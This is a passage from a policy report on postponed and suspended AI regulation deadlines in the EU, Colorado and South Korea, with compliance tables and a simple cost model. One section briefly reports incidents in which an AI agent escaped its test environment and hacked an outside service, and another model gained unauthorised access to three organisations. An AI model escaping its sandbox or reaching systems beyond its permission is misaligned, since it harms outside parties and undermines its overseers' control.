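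The later deadline for older models distorts the count in the other direction. Microsoft accounts for 20 of the 80 summaries, and about a dozen of those cover models from before August 2025, such as Phi-1 and Phi-2. These models don't need a summary until August 2027. Without these early summaries, the share for December would be about 60 per cent.

The lists are more informative company by company.

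| Provider | Summaries found | Models judged to lack one | Transparency grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 2 | 14 | C+ |
| Anthropic | 9 | 6 | C to C+ |
| OpenAI | 7 | 4 | C+ |
| Mistral | 5 | 2 | C |
| Microsoft | 20 | 1 | D to C+ |
| Meta | 3 | 0 | C |
| IBM | 0 | 4 | None |
| Black Forest Labs | 1 | 4 | B |
| Bria AI | 2 | 1 | B+ |
| Swiss AI Initiative | 2 | 0 | B+ to A |

Signing the code does not seem to have made much difference to compliance with this duty. Google signed but is missing the most summaries, partly because it releases many models and groups them into families. Meta refused to sign, and the researchers list none of its models as missing a summary. Provider size also explains only part of the difference. Small providers received the best grades, but Black Forest Labs, a small German developer of image models, is missing four summaries, and the Italian company Almawave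 has published none for its three listed models. Among small providers, the January search counted only those that had published summaries.

Anthropic's six missing summaries are all for Claude Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 or earlier versions, while every listed model from Opus 4.7 onwards has a summary. The company seems to have started publishing summaries without going back to the models it had released earlier in the grace period. If other firms did the same, the year without penalties left a gap in the record that enforcement has not yet closed.

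### Whether safety duties fared differently

The European Commission is more positive about safety in its account of the year. It says that most of the relevant providers signed the code and are following it to assess and reduce systemic risks, and that the dialogues were meant to improve how they do so. The Commission has an interest in showing that its approach worked, but it may be right. Discussing risk assessments with providers for a year gives the AI Office a chance to notice gaps. A confidential assessment also exposes a company to less legal risk than a public list of whose work it copied.

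Outsiders cannot check any of this, because the assessments are mostly confidential. In the French cookie campaign, compliance improved faster where outsiders could see it. Here companies could instead be doing more on the duties they discuss in private than on those the public can see, but nobody outside the AI Office has the evidence to confirm it.

The AI Office faced its first difficult case in the summer of 2026. An OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites Euronews, both companies voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests.

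The documents provided voluntarily suggest that the dialogues had made cooperation normal. OpenAI also filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required (Hennis, *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, 2026). But the office still needed its legal powers to get the information it wanted, and a year earlier it could only have asked for that information.

It is also unclear whether the Act covers what happened. Some lawyers argue that its research exemption puts the testing of unreleased models outside the office's authority, and Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as a test of that limit. If the lawyers are right, a company could comply fully with the safety duties without being accountable to the office for an agent that escapes during a test.

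### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that the office had asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. The office also asked some developers of the most advanced models how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the models' use after release.

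Henna Virkkunen, the technology commissioner, told Euractiv that the Commission had contacted developers that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal requests about copyright. It did not contact some providers about safety because it had already been in close dialogue with them. A company's conduct during the year without penalties therefore affected how the office treated it afterwards. The conditions on the American railways' second extension had a similar effect, though Congress wrote those down in advance.

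A company that ignores a first request can receive a second, and faces a fine if it ignores that too. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, describes supervision before August as very cooperative and takes the requests to mean that the office now expects companies to have used that time to prepare.

Questions about the summer's incidents continued into the autumn. On 9 October the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic. By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). It wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor.

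The Commission does not appear to have fined any provider by then. In an open letter, three advocacy groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders to go further and use evaluations, fines and withdrawal from the market where necessary. They also pointed out that the most demanding duties rely on providers' statements about themselves, and asked for the means to verify those statements.

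Four months without a fine is not unusual for the Commission. Christoph compares the AI Act with the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, whose main duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Christoph argues that platforms nevertheless took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission investigating. This is plausible but untested, since he offers no measurements of their compliance.

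### Preparing or waiting

The year can be read as orderly preparation. The template arrived nine days before the duty and the code only a few weeks before it, so companies had to work out what the rules meant while subject to them. The AI Office used the year to talk to companies and build its systems. By the first week of enforcement, researchers could find summaries for about two-thirds of the models they thought needed one, although nobody had been punished. The owner of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1, two older image models, also said on Hugging Face that it had retired them partly to get ahead of the Act's requirements for 2026.

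This explanation fits the large firms' handling of the summary less well. Seven months after the duty began, they had published nothing that met the requirement, although several much smaller teams had completed the same form in under six months. The summaries the large firms eventually published were often vague, though a year of gathering information would be expected to produce more detail. They may have had the information and chosen to withhold it.

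Open Future suggested in December 2025 that the companies were delaying and waiting for someone else to publish the first full summary. A detailed summary could help copyright holders sue, so each company had a reason to let another go first. Open Future also suspected that companies did not want to reveal that they had all trained on much the same data. With either motive, a company that was certain penalties would begin on 2 August 2026 could still have gained by publishing on 1 August instead of a year earlier.

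Waiting is therefore weak evidence for the credibility account. The large firms' behaviour around August suggests that they believed the Commission would keep to the date. If they had expected it to move or ignore the date, they would have had little reason to publish before the first request went out. The main harm visible so far is that copyright holders had almost no information about the leading models for a year, and some models from that year still have no summary.

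It would help to know exactly when each company published its summaries. A steady flow through the spring would suggest that companies released them as they finished them, and a rush in late July would suggest that they had held them back. Archived copies of the companies' web pages could show the dates for at least some models.

All providers had the same year without penalties, so the European figures have no comparison group. California could provide a partial one, because its training-data disclosure law, AB 2013, began to apply in January 2026, in the middle of the European grace period. If the same firms promptly published what California required but left the European form empty, the lack of penalties in Europe would be a likely reason. However, the two laws require different levels of detail, so one might be much easier to meet.

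The 2 August 2027 deadline for older models will test the credibility account more directly, because the same authority will enforce the same duty on many of the same firms. Companies that learned in 2026 that the Commission keeps its dates should have their remaining summaries ready by then, as Microsoft already does for many of its older models. If the August 2026 requests lead to no consequences for companies that still have not published, others may decide that they won't be penalized for a missing summary even after the grace period ends.

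## Postponed AI deadlines in the European Union and Colorado

The European Union began enforcing its rules for general-purpose AI models on time, but it postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Colorado postponed its AI law twice and replaced it before it ever applied. Companies that were unprepared on the original dates broke no law, so they avoided the legal risk that Apple and Google took with TikTok. No later government can fine them for missing those dates.

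A postponement can still make a deadline less credible, because companies have to guess whether the next date will also move. A statutory date should be more believable than a regulator's promise, because changing it takes a vote. When lawmakers change it shortly before it arrives, companies learn that even a statutory deadline is negotiable. How much this discourages preparation depends on why the date moved and what companies expect the law to require at the new one.

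### What the European Union postponed

The high-risk rules cover matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 to stand-alone systems, such as software that screens job applicants, and a year later to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules* reports that negotiators for the Parliament and the national governments reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026. The European Parliament (2026) adopted the text on 16 June, and the governments did so on 29 June.

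The table uses dates from the law firm Cooley. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised scheme in which companies can test AI systems.

| Duty | Original date | Date after the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Telling people that they are talking to a chatbot | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
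| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Governments' duty to have a regulatory sandbox | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |

The lesson a company draws depends on which deadlines it thinks are comparable. Under the counting rule in the earlier example, a company that weighs the six deadlines for businesses equally would put *q*, the chance of enforcement on time, at 3/6, or 0.5. It would still prepare, since the threshold was 0.4. A company that looks only at the high-risk deadlines would see that the Union had postponed both.

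The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official European standard is legally presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. Without a standard, it has to decide for itself what the law's general wording requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the others were still in development.

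Governments were also late to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules and to approve the bodies that would assess some of the systems. Poland's AI enforcement office, for example, opened on 28 October 2026, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%*, 2026).

These reasons fit the capacity account. But the standards bodies missed their first deadline 16 months before the rules were due to apply. The Commission could have proposed a delay then, when fewer companies would have spent money preparing for the original date.

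### Tying the date to the standards

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) tied the start of the rules to a formal Commission decision that enough standards, specifications or guidelines were available. Stand-alone systems would then have had six months to comply, and AI in products twelve. Without that decision, the rules would have begun on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products.

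If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, the rules would have applied to stand-alone systems from 1 September 2027 and to products from 1 March 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would have made no difference to stand-alone systems, because the final date would have arrived first.

This mechanism would have started the rules early if the standards were ready early, but a company could have had as little as six months' notice of its deadline. Anyone who wanted the rules to start later would also have benefited from slow work on the standards, much as American livestock farms benefited from each further year of study.

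Several governments preferred a fixed date. In their comments on a draft, collected in the Council of the EU's *(Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026), Denmark agreed with definite deadlines and Ireland called a fixed and predictable extension essential for legal certainty.

The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), fixed the deadlines at the latest dates the Commission's proposal had allowed, so companies now know when the rules will apply. Even if the standards bodies finish in early 2027, the rules for stand-alone systems will not apply until December.

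If the standards are still missing in late 2027, the case for another delay will be as strong as it was in 2025. The legislators anticipated this and wrote that the Commission should have its supporting measures ready in time "to avoid further delays". That instruction is in a recital, the explanatory part of a European law, and carries no penalty for lateness. Denmark had wanted guidance at least six months before the rules apply, but the final law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring AI systems after sale. That is three months before companies with stand-alone systems need it.

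### Eight months of uncertainty

From November 2025 until late July 2026, the legal deadline was still 2 August 2026, although the Commission had argued for moving it. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that a deal expected in late April was delayed because negotiators disagreed about AI in regulated products. Finland had warned that adding new matters to the package would delay its adoption until closer to August, and that companies needed notice well before then. The EU published the omnibus regulation on 24 July, and it took effect three days later. Garrigues' *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published* called this "the very last minute".

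A company deciding in January 2026 whether to finish its preparations had good reason to stop. In the worked example, if the company saw a 10 per cent chance that the August date would hold, the expected cost of waiting was 0.5 million, compared with 2 million to prepare.

The proposal also made the original deadline harder to keep, because each company that stopped work in January added to the number that could not comply in August. This is the time inconsistency described earlier. The argument is based on companies' incentives, not on a count of how many stopped. A faster decision would have reduced the problem, since companies would have known their deadline in winter.

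### Systems already on the market

The AI Act has always applied its high-risk rules to systems launched before the rules' start date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The 2026 law clarified that this exemption covers a whole type and model, so a provider that has lawfully sold one unit before the date can go on selling others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

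For some systems, the delay is therefore much longer than 16 months. Under the original deadline, a hypothetical hiring tool launched in October 2026 would have had to meet the high-risk rules from its first day on the market. Now its provider can sell it to private employers indefinitely without meeting those rules, as long as the provider does not change the tool significantly after 2 December 2027.

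This gives providers a reason to launch before the deadline and to avoid redesigns after it. A provider might even put off a safety improvement because the change could bring the whole system under the rules. The exemption may not last long, because companies update AI products often, but that depends largely on which updates the authorities treat as significant.

### The shorter extension for marking content

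The Union was stricter about marking AI-generated content. The Act requires providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Providers of new systems had to comply from 2 August 2026. The Commission proposed six more months for systems already on the market, because adding marks to an existing product takes time, but the final law allowed only four.

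The extension ended on schedule on 2 December 2026, as 凤凰网 and a Polish report, iMagazine's *AI Act od dziś z nowymi obowiązkami* (2026), confirmed that day. A provider that does not mark its output faces the same maximum fine as one that breaks the rules on general-purpose models. According to 凤凰网, officials were still drafting detailed standards for the marks. Unfinished standards had been the main argument for delaying the high-risk rules by 16 months, but they did not lead to a second delay of the marking duty.

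Keeping this deadline should help the Union's credibility a little, but it required no new decision, because a deadline written into law takes effect unless legislators change it. The authorities will have to decide how to respond when they find a provider that has not complied. It is too early to know what they will do, or how many older systems now mark their output.

### Arguments over the European delay

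Supporters mostly argued that companies could not sensibly prepare for rules whose details were missing. A Parliament press release, reposted in PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, presented the postponement as a way to prevent legal uncertainty. Cooley also thought the missing standards left companies unsure how to show compliance. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks were pleased, although they still had to tell customers about chatbots from August.

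A delay saves banks money, so their support for it does not show that they needed it. The Commission estimated that its whole package would save between €297 million and €433 million. It did no impact assessment, saying that the changes were technical and that there were no alternatives worth comparing.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that Brussels had only bought itself time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too strict, and the postponement left most of them in place. Raposo expects the same dispute to return before December 2027. Someone who wants strict rules could expect this too, because if many companies agree with Raposo, they have a reason to spend the extra months lobbying for weaker rules.

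The Commission could have compared at least one alternative. The Union had faced a similar problem with medical devices, when there were too few approved bodies to assess them under new safety rules. In 2023 it extended the deadline only for manufacturers that had applied to one of these bodies and signed a contract with it by set dates. The AI delay covers every provider, whether or not it has started work on compliance.

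The same condition would not have suited most stand-alone AI systems, because only biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces, may need an outside assessor. A company selling hiring software, for example, would have had no assessor to apply to. The Union could instead have asked such companies to list their high-risk systems and file a plan with yearly targets, as the United States required of its railways. Companies can do much of that without a finished standard, and regulators would have learned which ones were falling behind.

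### Colorado's two delays

Colorado passed its AI Act in May 2024. The law, due to take effect on 1 February 2026, required companies to protect people from discrimination by AI systems used in important decisions, such as those about jobs, housing and health care. Governor Jared Polis signed it despite having "reservations", according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), published by the privacy group EPIC.

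Lawmakers tried and failed to amend the act in their regular 2025 session. In a six-day special session that August, they again could not agree on changes to the duties, so they postponed the act instead. GovTech reports that Polis signed the delay on 28 August, moving the date to 30 June 2026.

President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws named the Colorado act, as Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* describes. In April 2026 the AI company xAI sued to block the act, mainly on free speech grounds, and the US Department of Justice moved to join the case. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, agreed not to enforce the act until he had finished writing rules or the legislature had amended it, according to the law blog Alston Privacy. A federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement on 27 April, according to Enterprise DNA, a technology vendor.

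In May the legislature replaced the act and set a new start date of 1 January 2027. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) reports votes of 57 to 6 and 34 to 1. Polis signed the bill on 14 May, according to Lowenstein's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

The new law requires much less of companies. IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency* explains that companies no longer have a general duty of care and do not need risk management programmes or impact assessments. They must still tell people when software influences an important decision about them. If they turn someone down, they must explain why within 30 days, and the person can ask for a human to review the decision, according to 葉 (2026), in *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任*. Until 2030, a company will have 60 days to correct a breach before facing enforcement,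 unless the breach is intentional or repeated.

### Did the first delay lead to the second?

The timing of the first delay made another one easier. The legislature's 2026 session ended on 13 May, about seven weeks before the new start date, so lawmakers could change the act again before anyone had to comply. If the act had started in February, companies would already have been complying for three months when the legislature voted. After the first delay, Reed Smith's *Colorado AI Act Delayed* told businesses that they might get some relief through an amendment in 2026, which gave companies that read it a reason to wait.

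But the dispute that led to the first delay began before it. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026) reports that attempts to amend the act spanned two years and three legislative sessions. Reed Smith also found that businesses were struggling to implement the act after nearly two years, so at least some of their difficulty began before any deadline was postponed. Businesses may have expected a delay from the start, but the delay cannot have caused that expectation.

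The federal order and the lawsuit came later, and neither depended on the first postponement. xAI objected mainly to what the act required, so a later start date would not have resolved its objection. Mondaq's *What to Know About Colorado's Repeal and Replacement* attributes the repeal to a combination of political, economic and legal pressure.

In 2026 the Colorado legislature removed the duties that businesses had found hardest to accept. If unprepared companies had been the main problem, lawmakers could have moved the date again and left the duties alone. The same disagreement probably caused both delays, and the first delay contributed to the second by leaving time for another legislative session. Colorado is therefore weak evidence that one missed deadline causes the next. The American tax amnesties are better evidence that repeated relief does harm, because the share of profit that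 companies paid in state tax fell most after a third or later amnesty.

### The January 2027 deadline

The counting rule would give Colorado too low a value of *q*, zero, because the state has not yet kept a start date for this law. The 2024 act had powerful opponents from the beginning, including some who had helped to pass it, whereas nearly every legislator voted for its replacement. A weaker law protects people less, but if it has broad support, its deadline can be more believable than that of a stronger law that many of its own sponsors want to change.

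Businesses are still asking for more time. The attorney general published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised version in October, keeping the January date. In a letter with the revised rules, the attorney general's office said it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. This amounts to lenient early enforcement, in addition to the two postponements and the 60-day right to correct breaches.

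In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) replied for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a national business lobby, that this promise does not bind the attorney general and gives companies nothing concrete to plan around. The Chamber asked for at least twelve months after publication of the final rules or, failing that, a grace period or staged deadlines. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar pressure from technology and banking groups. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked for stronger rules.

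The credibility account predicts such requests, but the businesses also have a fair complaint about capacity. The attorney general has until 1 January, the day the law takes effect, to finish the rules that will help define which software the law covers. A company could have only weeks to read the final version before it must comply.

*A view from DC* reports that the date had not changed by 20 November (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). If it stays the same, Colorado will be able to compare companies that had prepared for the 2024 act with companies that had not. Those that had prepared should comply sooner if their earlier work was useful, but if they comply later, they may have learned to wait.

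### The cost of preparing on time

The earlier worked example assumed that a company which waits pays nothing if the deadline moves. That is true only if the duty disappears. Usually the company still has to comply later. Let *L* be the cost of doing so, in millions and in today's money. Waiting then has an expected cost of 5*q* + *L*(1 − *q*), while preparing now costs 2. The company should prepare now if

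*q* > (2 − *L*)/(5 − *L*).

The table applies this to three possible outcomes, using a delay of 16 months and interest of 6 per cent a year. At that rate, a payment of 2 million after the delay is worth about 1.85 million today. In the second row, the narrower duties cost 0.8 million to meet, and the company's earlier work would cover all of them.

| What happens after the deadline moves | Later cost (*L*) | The company prepares now if *q* is above |
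|---|---|---|
| The same duties apply 16 months later | 1.85 | 0.05 |
| Narrower duties apply 16 months later | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| The duties never apply | 0 | 0.40 |

If lawmakers postpone the deadline but keep the duties the same, a company that prepared on time loses only about 0.15 million, the interest on money it would have had to spend anyway. Preparing is then justified even if the original date has only a small chance of holding. If lawmakers also cut the duties, the loss is 1.26 million. The size of the loss affects the credibility of the next deadline because companies will remember it.

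Colorado is an example of the second row. The new law required neither the risk management programme nor the impact assessments that a company might have prepared for February 2026. Mondaq advised businesses preparing for the original act to "recalibrate their efforts". Some of the work may still be useful, such as for defending a discrimination case or meeting another state's rules, but a competitor that waited avoided most of the expense.

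The European delay is closer to the first row, since most of the duties survived, so the law firm Cooley told companies not to "stand down on compliance planning". Companies that prepared early could still lose more than the interest on the money they spent. They had to work without standards and may need to redo documents when the standards appear. The 2026 law also narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a company may have prepared a product feature that no longer counts as high-risk. AI in machinery will now mostly follow the machinery safety rules instead of the Act's.

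The exemption for older systems puts some European companies in the third row. If a provider launches before December 2027 and does not expect to change the design significantly, it will have no later compliance costs unless it sells to public authorities. An exempt provider has little reason to prepare, even if it is certain the Union will keep the new date.

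## South Korea's suspension of AI fines and investigations

South Korea let its AI Basic Act take effect on schedule, on 22 January 2026, but suspended enforcement, whereas the European Union and Colorado moved the dates in their laws. The Ministry of Science and ICT (information and communication technology) said that for at least a year it would generally neither fine companies nor open fact-finding investigations. This is the purest AI case of announced non-enforcement, but the suspension was still in place in early December 2026, so there is no later compliance to measure yet.

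### Three sets of duties and a small fine

Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides the requirements into three tracks. The transparency duties affect the most companies. Anyone who offers a product based on generative or high-impact AI must tell users in advance, and must label what generative AI produces. Images, audio and video that people could mistake for real need a clearer notice. 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, mentions exceptions for products that obviously use AI and for AI used only for a company's internal work.

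The second track covers high-impact AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's safety or basic rights in listed areas such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring, lending and the assessment of school pupils. Before launch, a company must check for itself whether its system qualifies. If it does, the company needs a risk management plan, a way to explain the system's results and measures to protect users.

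The third track sets safety duties only for models that were trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations (ten times the European threshold), use state-of-the-art technology, and could broadly affect basic rights. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, reported that officials called these duties a legislative first. Min, in *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, expects very few models to meet the criteria.

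The top fine is 30 million won, about $21,000. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), it applies to companies that fail to tell users about AI, fail to appoint a required local representative, disobey a corrective order or refuse an inspection. Neglecting the risks of a hiring system is not on that list, so the ministry could fine a company for it only if it discovered the neglect, ordered the company to correct it and the company disobeyed.

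A fine of this size would not worry a large company, which may find it cheaper to pay once than to build labels into a product. An order is a stronger threat because the ministry can suspend a service that endangers safety. But officials can hardly issue an order without first investigating the company. Suspending investigations may therefore weaken the Act more than suspending fines does.

### How a request for delay became a suspension

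Companies asked for relief long before the Act applied. At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, the industry called for a grace period of two to three years, according to Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time*. At least one lawmaker proposed delaying the Act until January 2029, according to Lee's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). But MLex's *AI law revision may not proceed quickly* reported that a bill to delay the regulatory provisions was unlikely to get an early review.

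The ministry could achieve much the same result without a vote. In June 2025 it reported to the new president's planning team that it might suspend the fines, and that this would work much like delaying the provision behind them. Yoo (2025) saw a copy of the report for *South Korea may delay AI law's fine provision for some time*. In September the ministry published a draft decree containing the detailed rules under the Act. According to official ministry documents quoted by Min, the aim was an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium". Min calls the resulting system "largely an empty shell".

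That criticism is fair about penalties but overstates the legal effect. In 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] '고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, a lawyer advising companies points out that the ministry has deferred the sanctions but not the duties. The suspension also leaves other laws in force. Min himself expects South Korea to regulate AI mainly through its data protection law, which has a strong enforcement agency.

The ministry said it wanted to limit confusion and give companies time to prepare, and it planned to improve its guidance during the suspension, according to Digital Today's *South Korea to enforce AI Framework Act requiring watermarking of AI-generated content*. It published the transparency guideline on 21 January, one day before the Act took effect. Companies could not have prepared properly in a day, so the capacity account supports some delay. But the ministry was partly to blame for the shortage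 of time. Lee notes that it had promised a draft decree by the end of June 2025 and delivered it more than two months late.

The relief also seems to have grown. The revised draft of November 2025 provided for at least a year without fines. Just before the Act took effect, the ministry confirmed that it would hold off on investigations too (Yoo, 2026, *South Korea becomes second after EU to fully implement comprehensive AI law*).

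### "At least a year"

The Korean announcement sets only a minimum length for the suspension, so companies have to guess when it will end. The European Union's year without penalties for general-purpose models, by contrast, had an end date in the law.

If a company thinks there is a 50% chance on each anniversary that the ministry will end the relief, it would expect the relief to last 1/0.5, or two years, on average. At 25%, it would expect four years. Two companies that read the same announcement could therefore plan very differently, and the one that expects a long wait has little reason to spend money on compliance in 2026.

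The wording lets the ministry extend the suspension without breaking a promise, so under the earlier counting rule an extension would not be a missed deadline. But starting penalties on 22 January 2027 would not count as meeting a deadline either, so the ministry has given up an easy way to show that it meets deadlines. Companies may still treat the first anniversary as the deadline and lower their estimate of *q* if enforcement does not begin then.

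American livestock farms have spent two decades under relief from enforcement that also had no fixed end date. The Korean relief should be easier to end, because the ministry does not have to solve a scientific problem first.

### The effect of not investigating

Article 40 of the Act covers investigations and Article 43 covers fines (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026, official English version). The ministry could therefore have suspended one power and used the other. In a soft launch, it would have suspended fines but kept investigating, and officials would have learned which companies were preparing.

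The ministry will begin enforcement knowing little about who complies. It will have no cases ready for the first weeks, when a few quick decisions would do most to convince other companies that it will enforce the rules. It will also struggle to judge whether the year of suspension helped, because it will have no 2026 inspection results to compare with those from 2027.

Companies also have less reason to keep records. As the lawyer 이 explains, a company that decides its system is not high-impact still needs a written record of why, to prove it did the mandatory check. For now, nobody is likely to ask for that record, but a careful company might write it anyway, especially if it thinks the ministry will later ask about products launched in 2026.

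The ministry will still investigate exceptional cases that cause serious social harm, such as deaths or human rights violations. This keeps some protection in place, but the ministry learns about a company only after something has gone badly wrong and become public. A hiring system that unfairly rejects thousands of applicants could count as violating their rights, but most of them would never know it had happened, as in New York.

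Even a small chance of an investigation is a burden for some companies. A small company could spend weeks answering officials even if it never pays a fine. Industry representatives raised concerns about the ministry's investigative powers at the February 2025 hearing, well before the relief. The relief has since made an investigation improbable, and an industry official who spoke to Digital Today about the deferral complained instead that it was unclear "who becomes subject to regulation and in what cases".

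### Questions to the support desk

The ministry opened a support desk on the day the Act took effect and runs it with the country's software industry association. Experts from bodies such as the AI Safety Institute help answer questions, and the desk keeps consultations confidential, according to MLex's *South Korea opens help desk as AI law takes effect* (2026). Confidentiality encourages companies to admit that they are not ready, but it also makes the desk a poor substitute for investigations if enforcement staff never learn what companies said.

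Digital Today reported that the desk received 172 enquiries in its first ten days, 78 by phone and 94 online. 조 (2026) reported in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* that the desk had received a total of 461 online consultations by late September.

| Subject of the online consultations | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency duties | 212 | 46% |
| Whether a system is high-impact | 117 | 25% |
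| Everything else | 132 | 29% |

Online questions fell from more than nine a day in the first ten days to about 1.5 a day over the following eight months. The guidelines may have answered the common questions, or companies may have stopped asking once they realised that no one would check. Monthly figures would help to separate these explanations, because companies that expect penalties in January 2027 should ask more questions as the date approaches.

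These figures count questions, so they show that some companies were trying to understand the law, but not how many acted on the answers or how many products carry a label. Labelling is the easiest of the duties to measure without legal power to investigate. A researcher could open the most popular Korean chatbots and image generators each month and record whether they tell users that they use AI.

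The main figure on readiness comes from a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups by Startup Alliance, an organisation that supports young companies. Lee reports that 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply. The survey preceded the final decree and guidelines, so it provides a baseline but does not measure the effect of the relief. It also covered only start-ups, which seldom have legal departments, and businesses were then asking for more time and had a reason to describe themselves as unprepared. Repeating the survey with the same companies would be much more informative than the original result.

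The guidelines are better evidence that the relief built some capacity. The ministry issued five, covering high-impact status, companies' responsibilities, impact assessments, transparency and the safety of advanced models. According to Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, the transparency guideline changed after about four months of comments. The final version makes compliance easier in two ways. It clarifies that the labelling duty falls on companies that provide AI services, not on their users, and it allows simpler labels for content that stays inside a service, such as a character's speech in a game, than for an image that people can download and share.

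But most of that work was complete when the relief began. The question for 2026 is whether the ministry used the year to settle what was still unclear.

### What companies still did not know

By autumn it had not settled the two issues companies asked about most. 조 reported in September that companies were confused about invisible watermarks, which software can detect but people cannot. The guideline allows them, but a company that uses one must also tell users at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the content. Critics said this requirement left little reason to use invisible watermarks. A legal expert told 조 that the developer of the underlying model should do the marking, because a company building a service on it may be unable to.

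The definition of high-impact AI is harder to fix. A system must fall within a listed area and also have a "significant" effect, which depends on factors such as how severe the harm could be and how much a person really controls the decision. A law professor at Hanyang University told 조 that people could reasonably reach different answers. The professor wanted the test in binding law, whereas the guidelines only interpret the Act.

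In November, lawyers were still finding basic gaps in the Act. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, reports a seminar at which Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, described a bank that builds its own AI to assess loan applications. The bank could argue that it provides loans, not AI, so the Act does not cover it and it need not tell applicants about the software. Kang said the law should rule out this reading, but did not say the reading was correct. It was also unclear whether the high-impact rules cover software that sets insurance premiums or trades shares automatically.

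A company can ask the ministry to confirm whether its system is high-impact, but only after making its own assessment, and the ministry's answer can take a long time. The support desk gives free advice but does not decide whether a system is high-impact. A company with a launch date may decide the question in its own favor, as New York employers could.

Kang said that some companies, rather than waiting, were considering a separate "medium-risk" group for services that could harm consumers even if the Act does not class them as high-impact. The capacity account would predict this, but the evidence is one lawyer's impression of a step the companies were only considering.

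The duties themselves may also change. Members of parliament proposed nine amendments to the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026, according to *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026). One would exempt simple editing, such as colour correction, from labelling. Another would make model developers responsible for machine-readable marks and service companies for visible ones. Others would add duties, for example by treating AI that assigns work to employees as high-impact.

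A company that makes photo-editing software now has reason to delay labeling, because it faces almost no risk of a penalty this year and may not have to label simple edits at all next year. As in Colorado, the prospect of narrower duties makes waiting more attractive. The Korean bills could have this effect even if none passes, as long as companies think one might.

Parliament passed a set of amendments before the relief began, and they took effect in July. They mainly help the industry. Companies can now get an official certificate that a product uses AI, which gives them advantages in selling to public bodies, as 뉴스토마토's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026) explains. Companies submit documents to the ministry under this scheme, but the certificate does not establish whether a product is high-impact.

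### After 22 January 2027

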